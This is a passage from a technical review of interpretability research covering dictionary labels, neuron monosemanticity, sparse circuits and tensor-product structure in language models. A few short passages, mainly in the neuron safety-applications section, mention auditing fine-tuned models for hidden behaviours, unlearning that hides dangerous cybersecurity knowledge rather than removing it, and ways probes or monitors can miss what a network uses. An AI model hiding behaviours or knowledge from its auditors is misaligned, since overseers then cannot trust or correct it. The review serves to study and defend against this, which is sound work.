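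O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that the faults arise because a dictionary trained on all kinds of text uses its entries for common, general patterns. They trained one only on medical text so that more of its entries could represent medical concepts. This suits a hospital that wants to inspect how a model handles diagnoses, but it means that no single dictionary covers the whole model.

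### Confirming a label

Reading the passages that activate an entry can show that its concept is usually present when the entry is active. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge entry on a scale from 0 to 3, and the strong activations matched the label very well. Weak activations also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks. It is harder to check the reverse, that the entry is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to do this on a large scale, and absorption makes the check important.

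Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect test both directions. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, which might be a bird's colour, and checked whether the entry matched to that attribute changed. This method would reveal an "animal" entry that does not respond to horses, but only if the images included a horse.

The inputs that activate an entry don't show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the entry's activation. The most careful example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* concerns an entry that responded to a misspelt variable in a computer program. The same misspelling in an English sentence didn't activate it, but dividing by zero did, so the researchers labelled it "code error" rather than "spelling mistake". When they raised its activation to three times its normal maximum, the model reported an error in a correct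 program. When they set it far below zero, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

In this test, lowering the activation is more informative than raising it, because lowering it removes something that was present and shows that the model had been relying on it. Raising it can push the model into states that never occur naturally. When the Golden Gate Bridge entry was set to ten times its maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weak evidence about the direction's role at ordinary strengths. A better test would stay within the normal range and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

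An intervention also needs a baseline for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues found that baseline autoencoders with random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a label unless it works better than the same edit with a random direction and with a direction learned from labelled examples. The effect should also be specific, so suppressing "code error" should change how the model handles faulty programs but not how it handles misspelt English. Templeton and colleagues tested only a few entries this closely, and chose them because they were easy to interpret, so most of the labels in a dictionary of millions of entries remain hypotheses.

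## Individual neurons as the discrete units

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders because they had given up on labelling a language model's own units. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon on neurons, the units inside a model's feedforward blocks. A neuron is part of the network itself, so labelling one doesn't depend on an autoencoder's reconstruction, which loses information.

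### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against treating individual neurons as the discrete units came from InceptionV1, an image network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer had an obvious meaning. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. An OpenAI project later used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. Nick Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 and started that project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

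The usual explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemantic neurons, whereas superposition is only one theory of why they occur. For example, a network might store just two features in two neurons, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so the features don't overlap, but each neuron responds to both and looks polysemantic. A network could also represent a feature as something other than a direction.

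If superposition is the right explanation, the things that activate a neuron may be an arbitrary collection that no short name would fit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. It showed how networks can pack features together, but it did not show how much large networks do this.

The main example from a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says they misread the circuit, because no later neuron takes that combination as input. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit that fits the theory.

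Some neurons had always looked meaningful. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers to detect features of a text using only a fixed number of neurons. Even when a classifier could use only one neuron, they found some that were highly relevant to particular features, but it was unclear whether such neurons were exceptions.

### What a neuron adds to the hidden state

In many current language models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of the hidden state, g and u. The first controls a gate, and the neuron's activation is

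g × sigmoid(g) × u.

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If g is −6 and u is still 2, the gate is almost closed and the activation is about −0.03. If g is 3 and u is −2, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.7. The model then multiplies the activation by the neuron's vector, w, and adds the result to the hidden state. Because w is the same for every input, the neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of it. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

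A feedforward block's output is the sum of what all its neurons add. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used this summed output, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the individual neuron activations. The gate acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with neurons, whereas the output's dimensions are not gated this way.

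Researchers tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes". They estimated how much each neuron affected the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed the others at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives. Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the model with every neuron fixed scores them equally. If the gap in the reduced model is 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also fixed only the neurons with the largest effects, to check that the preference disappeared.

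About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the mixed outputs. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, the activation circuits became as small as those built from sparse autoencoder entries. On another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

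This removes one argument for dictionaries, that neurons need much larger circuits than dictionary features to explain the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that helps "managers" agree with "like" may do something unrelated in a recipe, and a test that uses only subject-verb agreement sentences wouldn't reveal it.

### One main job for each pole

Cammarata's October 2026 essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

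Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new roles during training that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though the responses might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

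The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from image networks. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same network size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had several neurons for them. If networks combined unrelated things in one neuron when they ran out of neurons, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

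*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, an older image network. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This could support Cammarata's view that older designs caused the trouble, or it could mean that some networks spread their concepts over many neurons.

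The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent exaggerates how much has changed, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier project tested whether GPT-4's descriptions predicted the activations of whole neurons in GPT-2, while the new figure is an estimate for separate poles in a much larger model. A neuron with positive activations for tennis and negative ones for tax law would count as two poles, each with one meaning, although a person labelling the whole neuron would call it polysemantic. Counting poles separately is reasonable if every label specifies which pole it describes.

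### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the highest 3 per cent and the lowest 3 per cent of its activations.

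Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

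AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. Given only the description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The second model could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. Finally, the researchers disabled the neuron, which made the language model worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values the second model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

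The 95 per cent figure is the weakest of these results because the comparison was with random text. As with dictionary entries, a label that is much too broad can pass such a test. The 73 per cent figure is stronger evidence, since the guesses have to be right about where the neuron is active and how strongly, and the score depends on how the rest of the model uses the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, so it provides little evidence about weaker ones.

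inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's figures on sparsity all come from one model. Goodfire had also left that model's shared expert, which processes every token, out of the cut. Once the shared expert counts, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, and it needs at least 12 per cent to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

The reply measured 23 models in the same way. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold.

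These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a larger model may use more neurons. But they limit how useful labels can be, because even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, the list for a single word would be too long to read. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they asked a much narrower question, why the model preferred one form of a verb to another.

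inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations occur on only a few different tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens that reach it. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The router may therefore deserve much of the credit there. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

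### Labelling a neuron by its output

Most automatic labels describe the passages that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons add to the hidden state. They used the J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because the prompts' topics are unrelated, and an automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention the name. The neuron uses only its negative pole, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

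Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, so a label need not change from layer to layer. Facts were still spread across neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still follow how the model recalled it.

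The "John" neuron shows that a label can accurately describe a neuron's output without describing what activates it. Someone who knows that the neuron adds "John" can predict the effect of disabling it, but can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. "John" is also a word rather than a concept in the usual sense, since the two Johns share only a name. This result therefore concerns a different question from Cammarata's 90 per cent. The J-lens can also make mistakes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise, and describe a version that gives clearer readings.

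Even if every neuron had one meaning, the hidden state could still contain superposition. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds its own vector to a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles, so some neurons' vectors must overlap. Cammarata's evidence is about what activates neurons and does not rule out overlap between the vectors they add.

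Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. An AI agent or a simple search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their J-lens readings, without further training or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

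Comparing each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons suit this comparison because they exist in both models, whereas a dictionary would first have to fit both equally well. Another case study examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

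### Training a network to have separate units

Designers can try to make a network's neurons more separate during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, does this by limiting connections. After each training step, the procedure resets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. The study's models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

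The models learned to predict Python code. In one task, a model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the model's choice. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It does the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is held at average values, and the model fails the task without the circuit.

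In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding tokens. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1. A second attention head applies a threshold to tell a nested list from a flat one. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, since two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. As they predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

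Predicting a previously unknown mistake is better evidence for an explanation than fitting familiar examples. The mistake also shows that a unit can have a clear meaning without being discrete. The unit stores the list's depth as the strength of its activation, and a label such as "nested list" would leave out that strength, which explains why the model fails.

The models did not always develop a separate unit for each concept. Some parts of the quotation-mark circuit had other functions elsewhere in the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were too narrow. They analysed by hand three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

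Sparse training is so expensive that probably no one will build a leading model with it, so the researchers also tried to explain an ordinary model by pairing it with a sparse one. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's hidden state, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

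The 16-fold difference in circuit size is some evidence against the claim that ordinary networks are already clean. If their units were as separate as they could be, cutting connections should not have helped so much. But the comparison used small models trained only on code, so it doesn't directly test Cammarata's claim about larger models. A circuit can also be large even if each of its units has a clear meaning.

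### Concepts that form a shape

All these methods look for units that can each be named, but some concepts may not divide into such units. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects evidence that networks often arrange related concepts along curves or surfaces. Language models represent the months as a circle, with January between December and February and opposite July. Image models place colours on smooth surfaces according to hue, saturation and lightness.

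Suppose two neurons give a month's position on such a circle. January is (1, 0), February is (0.87, 0.5), March is (0.5, 0.87) and April is (0, 1). July and October are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Someone who looked only at activations stronger than 0.9 might label the neurons' four poles "January", "April", "July" and "October". These labels would fit the strongest examples but leave out the other eight months. The model can distinguish February from March by comparing the two neurons' activations, but this person would have ignored those activations because they are all weaker than 0.9.

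Straight directions also cause problems for interventions. The midpoint of the line from January to July is (0, 0), which isn't any month. Goodfire showed the problem with a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The hidden states for the car's different positions formed a curved string. When the researchers moved the hidden state along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere.

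Correct labels can also be misleading when a model represents something along a curve. In one language model, words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 sparse autoencoder entries that together reconstruct this curve. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "import-" and Norwegian terms. Each label describes the curve near one point, and none mentions rhyme. If neurons were labeled for short stretches of a curve, their labels would likewise leave out what the whole curve represents.

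Goodfire published both this work and the neuron studies, and the two are compatible. The label "February" would be accurate for a neuron whose gate opens only near February's place on the circle, even though the months form a continuous shape in the hidden state. Neurons like this would divide the circle into named parts, but a list of the names would not show that February lies between January and March. Experiments are needed to find out which arrangement is more common, and the neuron studies can't settle this if they leave out intermediate activations.

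### What counts as one concept

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on "what you view as 'one thing'". Among the neurons examined more closely, the share without arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97 per cent when only strong activations are counted, though these samples are small. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the exact percentage.

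That is a reasonable priority for someone trying to understand how networks learn, but the percentage matters to someone who wants to use a neuron as a symbol. A monitor built on the "do it yourself" neuron might raise an alarm at any word containing "iy", and knowing the neuron's history would explain the false alarm but not prevent it. People may also be too generous in judging passages to be related, since someone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things. One safeguard would be to mix real groups of activating passages with groups assembled at random, show them to people without saying which are which, and compare how often they find a single theme in each kind. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

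The case for ignoring weak activations rests mainly on Goodfire's finding that removing most of them does little harm to performance. That is good evidence about ordinary text, but an average can hide large losses on rare inputs. In an earlier attempt to train interpretable neurons, in 2022, Anthropic tried a new activation function, SoLU, which increased the share of neurons that matched recognisable concepts. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* suggests that the network may still have held many other features, which didn't line up with neurons and had a large effect only when none of the neuron-aligned features was present. If so, a researcher who keeps only strong activations would miss these features most of the time.

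testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results come from, and proposes trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People study networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on familiar text may fail on the inputs that cause it. The post suggests a simple standard for any explanation, that it should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

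## Symbolic structure that standard networks learn on their own

Correctly naming every active unit in a network would not show how the concepts fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, but a model that translates them has to keep track of which animal is chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position in the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network could do this only by implementing a symbolic machine. Recent experiments suggest that ordinary networks learn something close to one during training, without being designed to.

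### Binding words to positions

Most methods for finding features assume that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each feature. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (1, 1), leaving out the verb they share, so the sum doesn't show which animal is chasing the other.

A network could avoid the problem by using unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But the number of vectors would then grow too fast, as with the more specific features that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, and what the network learned about cats as subjects would not help it with cats as objects.

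Smolensky proposed a more economical scheme, the tensor product representation, described at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each word has one vector, called its filler, and each position has one, called its role. To bind a word to a position, the scheme multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the products in a matrix. The sum of the matrices for all the word-position pairs represents the whole sentence.

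Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The table gives each 2 × 2 matrix as its top row followed by its bottom row.

| Sentence | Matrix for the subject | Matrix for the object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and multiplying a sentence's matrix by a role vector recovers the word in that role. This operation is called unbinding. For the first sentence, multiplying the top row by the subject role gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and multiplying the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is "cats". The same steps give (0, 1), or "dogs", for the second sentence. Unbinding works for any word, so a rule about subjects doesn't have to mention cats or dogs.

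Each number in this matrix belongs to one combination of word and position, but the scheme doesn't require that. If the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" becomes (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6). The first number is now positive for cats in either role. Multiplying the matrix by the subject role still gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is "cats". A distributed representation can therefore have separate parts even when no single unit stands for any of them.

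Unbinding can be exact if no role vector is a combination of the others. When there are more roles than dimensions, it becomes approximate. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, Smolensky (1987) wrote that the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky had offered a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, whose team includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at the same structure during training. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's hidden states with the formula

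W × (sum of filler–role matrices) + b.

W and b turn the matrix into a vector of the right length, and can also rotate, stretch and shift the whole space. The researchers adjust W, b and all the filler and role vectors until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's hidden states. They then replace the hidden states with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right answer.

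Their first test used a small recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time. Its encoder turns a list of up to six letters into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder uses that vector to write the list backwards. All ten copies of the network correctly reversed every list in the test set. The letters were the fillers in the formula, but the researchers had to guess the roles, and they tried five possibilities.

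| Type of role | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third from last | 6 |
| Position from both ends | second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | present | 1 |

When the formula counted positions from both ends, the decoder gave the right answer from its vectors at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, and counting only from the left worked badly. This makes sense because a letter's place in the reversed list depends on its distance from the end. The formula with 729 roles did worse than the one with 21, so the number of adjustable values doesn't explain the success.

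The result is informative because the formula can't fit every possible network. If positions are counted from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A recurrent network's design doesn't force its hidden states to satisfy such equations.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs, including two kinds of transformer, the design behind most language models. Networks of each design learned to copy lists, reverse them, or take letters alternately from the two ends. The formula that used positions from both ends had an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. When networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the formula that ignored order also worked fairly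 well. The networks evidently rely on order mainly when the task requires it.

### Pairings left out of the fit

These results show that a hidden state is close to a sum of vectors, one for each pairing of a letter with its position, but not that the letter and the position contribute separately. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can assign an unrelated vector to each pairing, the wasteful scheme Smolensky's proposal was meant to avoid.

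McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula without some pairings of letter and position, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. The network itself had trained on all the pairings. If its vector for C in third place were unrelated to its vectors for C in other places and for other letters in third place, the formula could not predict it. With three missing pairings, the decoder could at best place the familiar letters and guess the order of the other three, which would be right one time in six.

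To check this reasoning, the researchers built two encoders whose structure they knew. One used tensor products, and the other gave every pairing of filler and role its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when all the pairings were familiar, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that fillers and roles are separate. With unfamiliar pairings, it succeeded on the tensor-product encoder but failed completely on the other.

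On networks that had learned their own representations, the formula did much better than elimination in eleven of the twelve combinations when several pairings were missing. In some cases this required a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needed. With two missing pairings, the penalty raised the formula's accuracy on one transformer from 54 to 97 per cent. The penalty favours a formula with shared parts, but the control with random vectors suggests that such a formula will predict new pairings only if the network's vectors share those parts.

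### What a language model stores at a full stop

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, not a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They examined Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. For each layer they examined, they trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding words from that vector alone.

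For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right, whether they received the model's vectors or the formula's. For lists of three to five nouns, the decoders usually reproduced more than 85 per cent of the lists exactly, and the formula's vectors worked about as well as the model's. For sentences with more varied grammar, the decoders usually reproduced more than half exactly.

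The formula fitted the varied sentences much better with positions counted from both ends than with grammatical positions such as "adjective describing the subject". This was still true when new decoders had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop seems mainly to store word order.

Surprisingly, the decoders did better on the formula's vectors for these sentences. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71 per cent with the model's own vectors and 96 per cent with the formula's, although the decoder had trained only on the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow a symbolic pattern imperfectly. The decoder learned to rely on that pattern, and the formula reproduces it without the irregularities.

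That explanation is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the language model's vector has partly lost. The decoder is a separate network, so its reliance on the pattern doesn't show that GPT-OSS relies on the pattern.

It is also unclear whether the irregularities are only noise. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted a similar formula to sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef". It explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the vectors of three models built to represent whole texts. For the full-stop vectors of three ordinary language models, they report only that it explained over 60 per cent. The sentences differ in just three words, and a model normally produces the same vector each time it processes the same sentence, so much of what the formula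 misses probably comes from how those words affect one another. A sum of separate pairings can't express these interactions, which could include useful information, such as how chefs and linguists are related.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, a position Smolensky took in 1988. On this view, symbols are central to describing what a network does, but the network approximates a symbol system and would match one exactly only in an idealised limit, perhaps with unlimited training or size. Limitivism differs from the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and from the view that a successful network must implement a symbol system exactly. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols may help a model combine strict structure with the fuzzier side of language, which would fit Boleda's account.

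### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, with the formula's vectors. They chose six tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly. For every token that differed between prompts, they replaced the vector at all 25 layers and then let the model write its answer.

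Under the formula that worked best, each token's vector records that token and all earlier ones. The formula's roles describe how two positions are related. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" includes "spy" in the role of "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". The number of roles ranged from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for code.

With these substitutes, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as before on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The table also gives results for examples with two pairings that the researchers had left out of the fit, but they used those same examples to tune the method. Elimination would give 50 per cent accuracy on them.

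| Task | Example | GPT-OSS, % correct | With two unfamiliar pairings, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | over 96 | 43 |
| Syllogisms | Say what follows from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" | 76 | 94 |
| Running code | Apply a function that puts "Q" at the front of a list | over 96 | 100 |
| Passive sentences | Turn "The spy helped the poet" into the passive | 94 | 100 |
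| Present tense | Change "recognized" to "recognizes" | over 96 | 100 |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes-or-no question | over 96 | 100 |

The tests on unfamiliar pairings used more uniform examples, which is probably why the score for syllogisms is higher than GPT-OSS's usual accuracy. In the final tests, when more pairings were missing, scores clearly beat elimination on the other five tasks but again not on arithmetic. There are few digits, so the formula may have had too little to learn from. GPT-OSS may also have begun to combine the numbers into partial results, which a list of digits and positions would not describe.

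The substitution covers only the vectors for the question. GPT-OSS still used its ordinary computation to do the multiplication, addition or word rearrangement as it wrote the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the model stores a problem, but much weaker evidence of how it solves one.

### Editing one part of a representation

If a representation is a sum of parts, researchers should be able to change one part without affecting the others. McCoy and colleagues tested this by subtracting the formula's vector for one pairing from the network's hidden state and adding the vector for another. For example, they took a hidden state for Q M Z, subtracted "Z in third place" and added "U in third place". In the small networks that stored a whole list in one vector, the output almost always changed as if the list had been Q M U.

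Across 31 types of edit tested on GPT-OSS, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. For example, in −2 + 3 × −4, changing the stored 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

Other edits changed a word's role instead of the word itself. For example, if the prompt contained "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the economists were polite. Moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause, such as "who helped the doctor", worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even though a verb sometimes had to change from singular to plural.

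Such an edit might encode only that a word comes earlier or later, so the researchers compared pairs of edits that move a word by the same distance. Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the grammatical change is different. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other.

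The separation was weaker for relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong edit still worked 39 per cent of the time in one direction and 61 per cent in the other, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for the right edit. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical roles, but not fully independently of word order.

The edits also showed where the model stores each kind of information. Changing only the vector at the word's own token was usually enough to replace one word with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role, because traces of the old role remained in the vectors of later tokens. Someone who labelled only the vector at "polite" could identify the word correctly and still miss much of the information about whom it describes.

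### Consequences for probes and dictionaries

Some widely used methods, such as linear probing, should work on any network with this structure. A linear probe that reads the subject of a sentence from a hidden state does the same job as unbinding. Zhang and McCoy calculated probes directly from their fitted formula, without training them as classifiers, and report that these performed about as well as ordinary probes.

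Analogies between vectors also follow. In small networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, taking the vector for 2 1 7, subtracting the one for 3 1 0 and adding the one for 3 5 0 should give the vector for 2 5 7, because everything else cancels. When the researchers did such sums with the networks' own vectors, the nearest vector was the expected one 99.2 per cent of the time. This unification is useful, but it also makes a successful probe weak evidence about how the rest of a hidden state is organised.

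This structure could lead sparse autoencoders to learn duplicate features. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a network that represents an ordered pair of items x and y as x + Ay, where the matrix A marks the second position. A dictionary trained on such vectors would probably have one entry for a duck in first position and another for a duck in second position. They call entries like these, which stand for the same concept, echo features. Researchers who knew A could group the entries, but someone with only the labels might take them for two unrelated features, or for two entries that both mean "duck".

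Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echoes could also make a network harder to control, though they did not observe this. In a hypothetical example, a hidden state records along one direction whether the current word is toxic, and along another whether the previous word was. A probe might detect toxic text well using only the second direction, while the network's next word depends mostly on the first. Removing the direction the probe found would then have little effect.

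### What a good fit leaves undecided

The researchers supplied the roles in these experiments. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a procedure for each task that assigned every token a role, based on their knowledge of arithmetic, code or grammar. They did this to study how a network represents structure separately from which structure it represents. An earlier version of the method learned roles on its own for a recurrent network, but nobody has shown that this works for a large language model on ordinary text.

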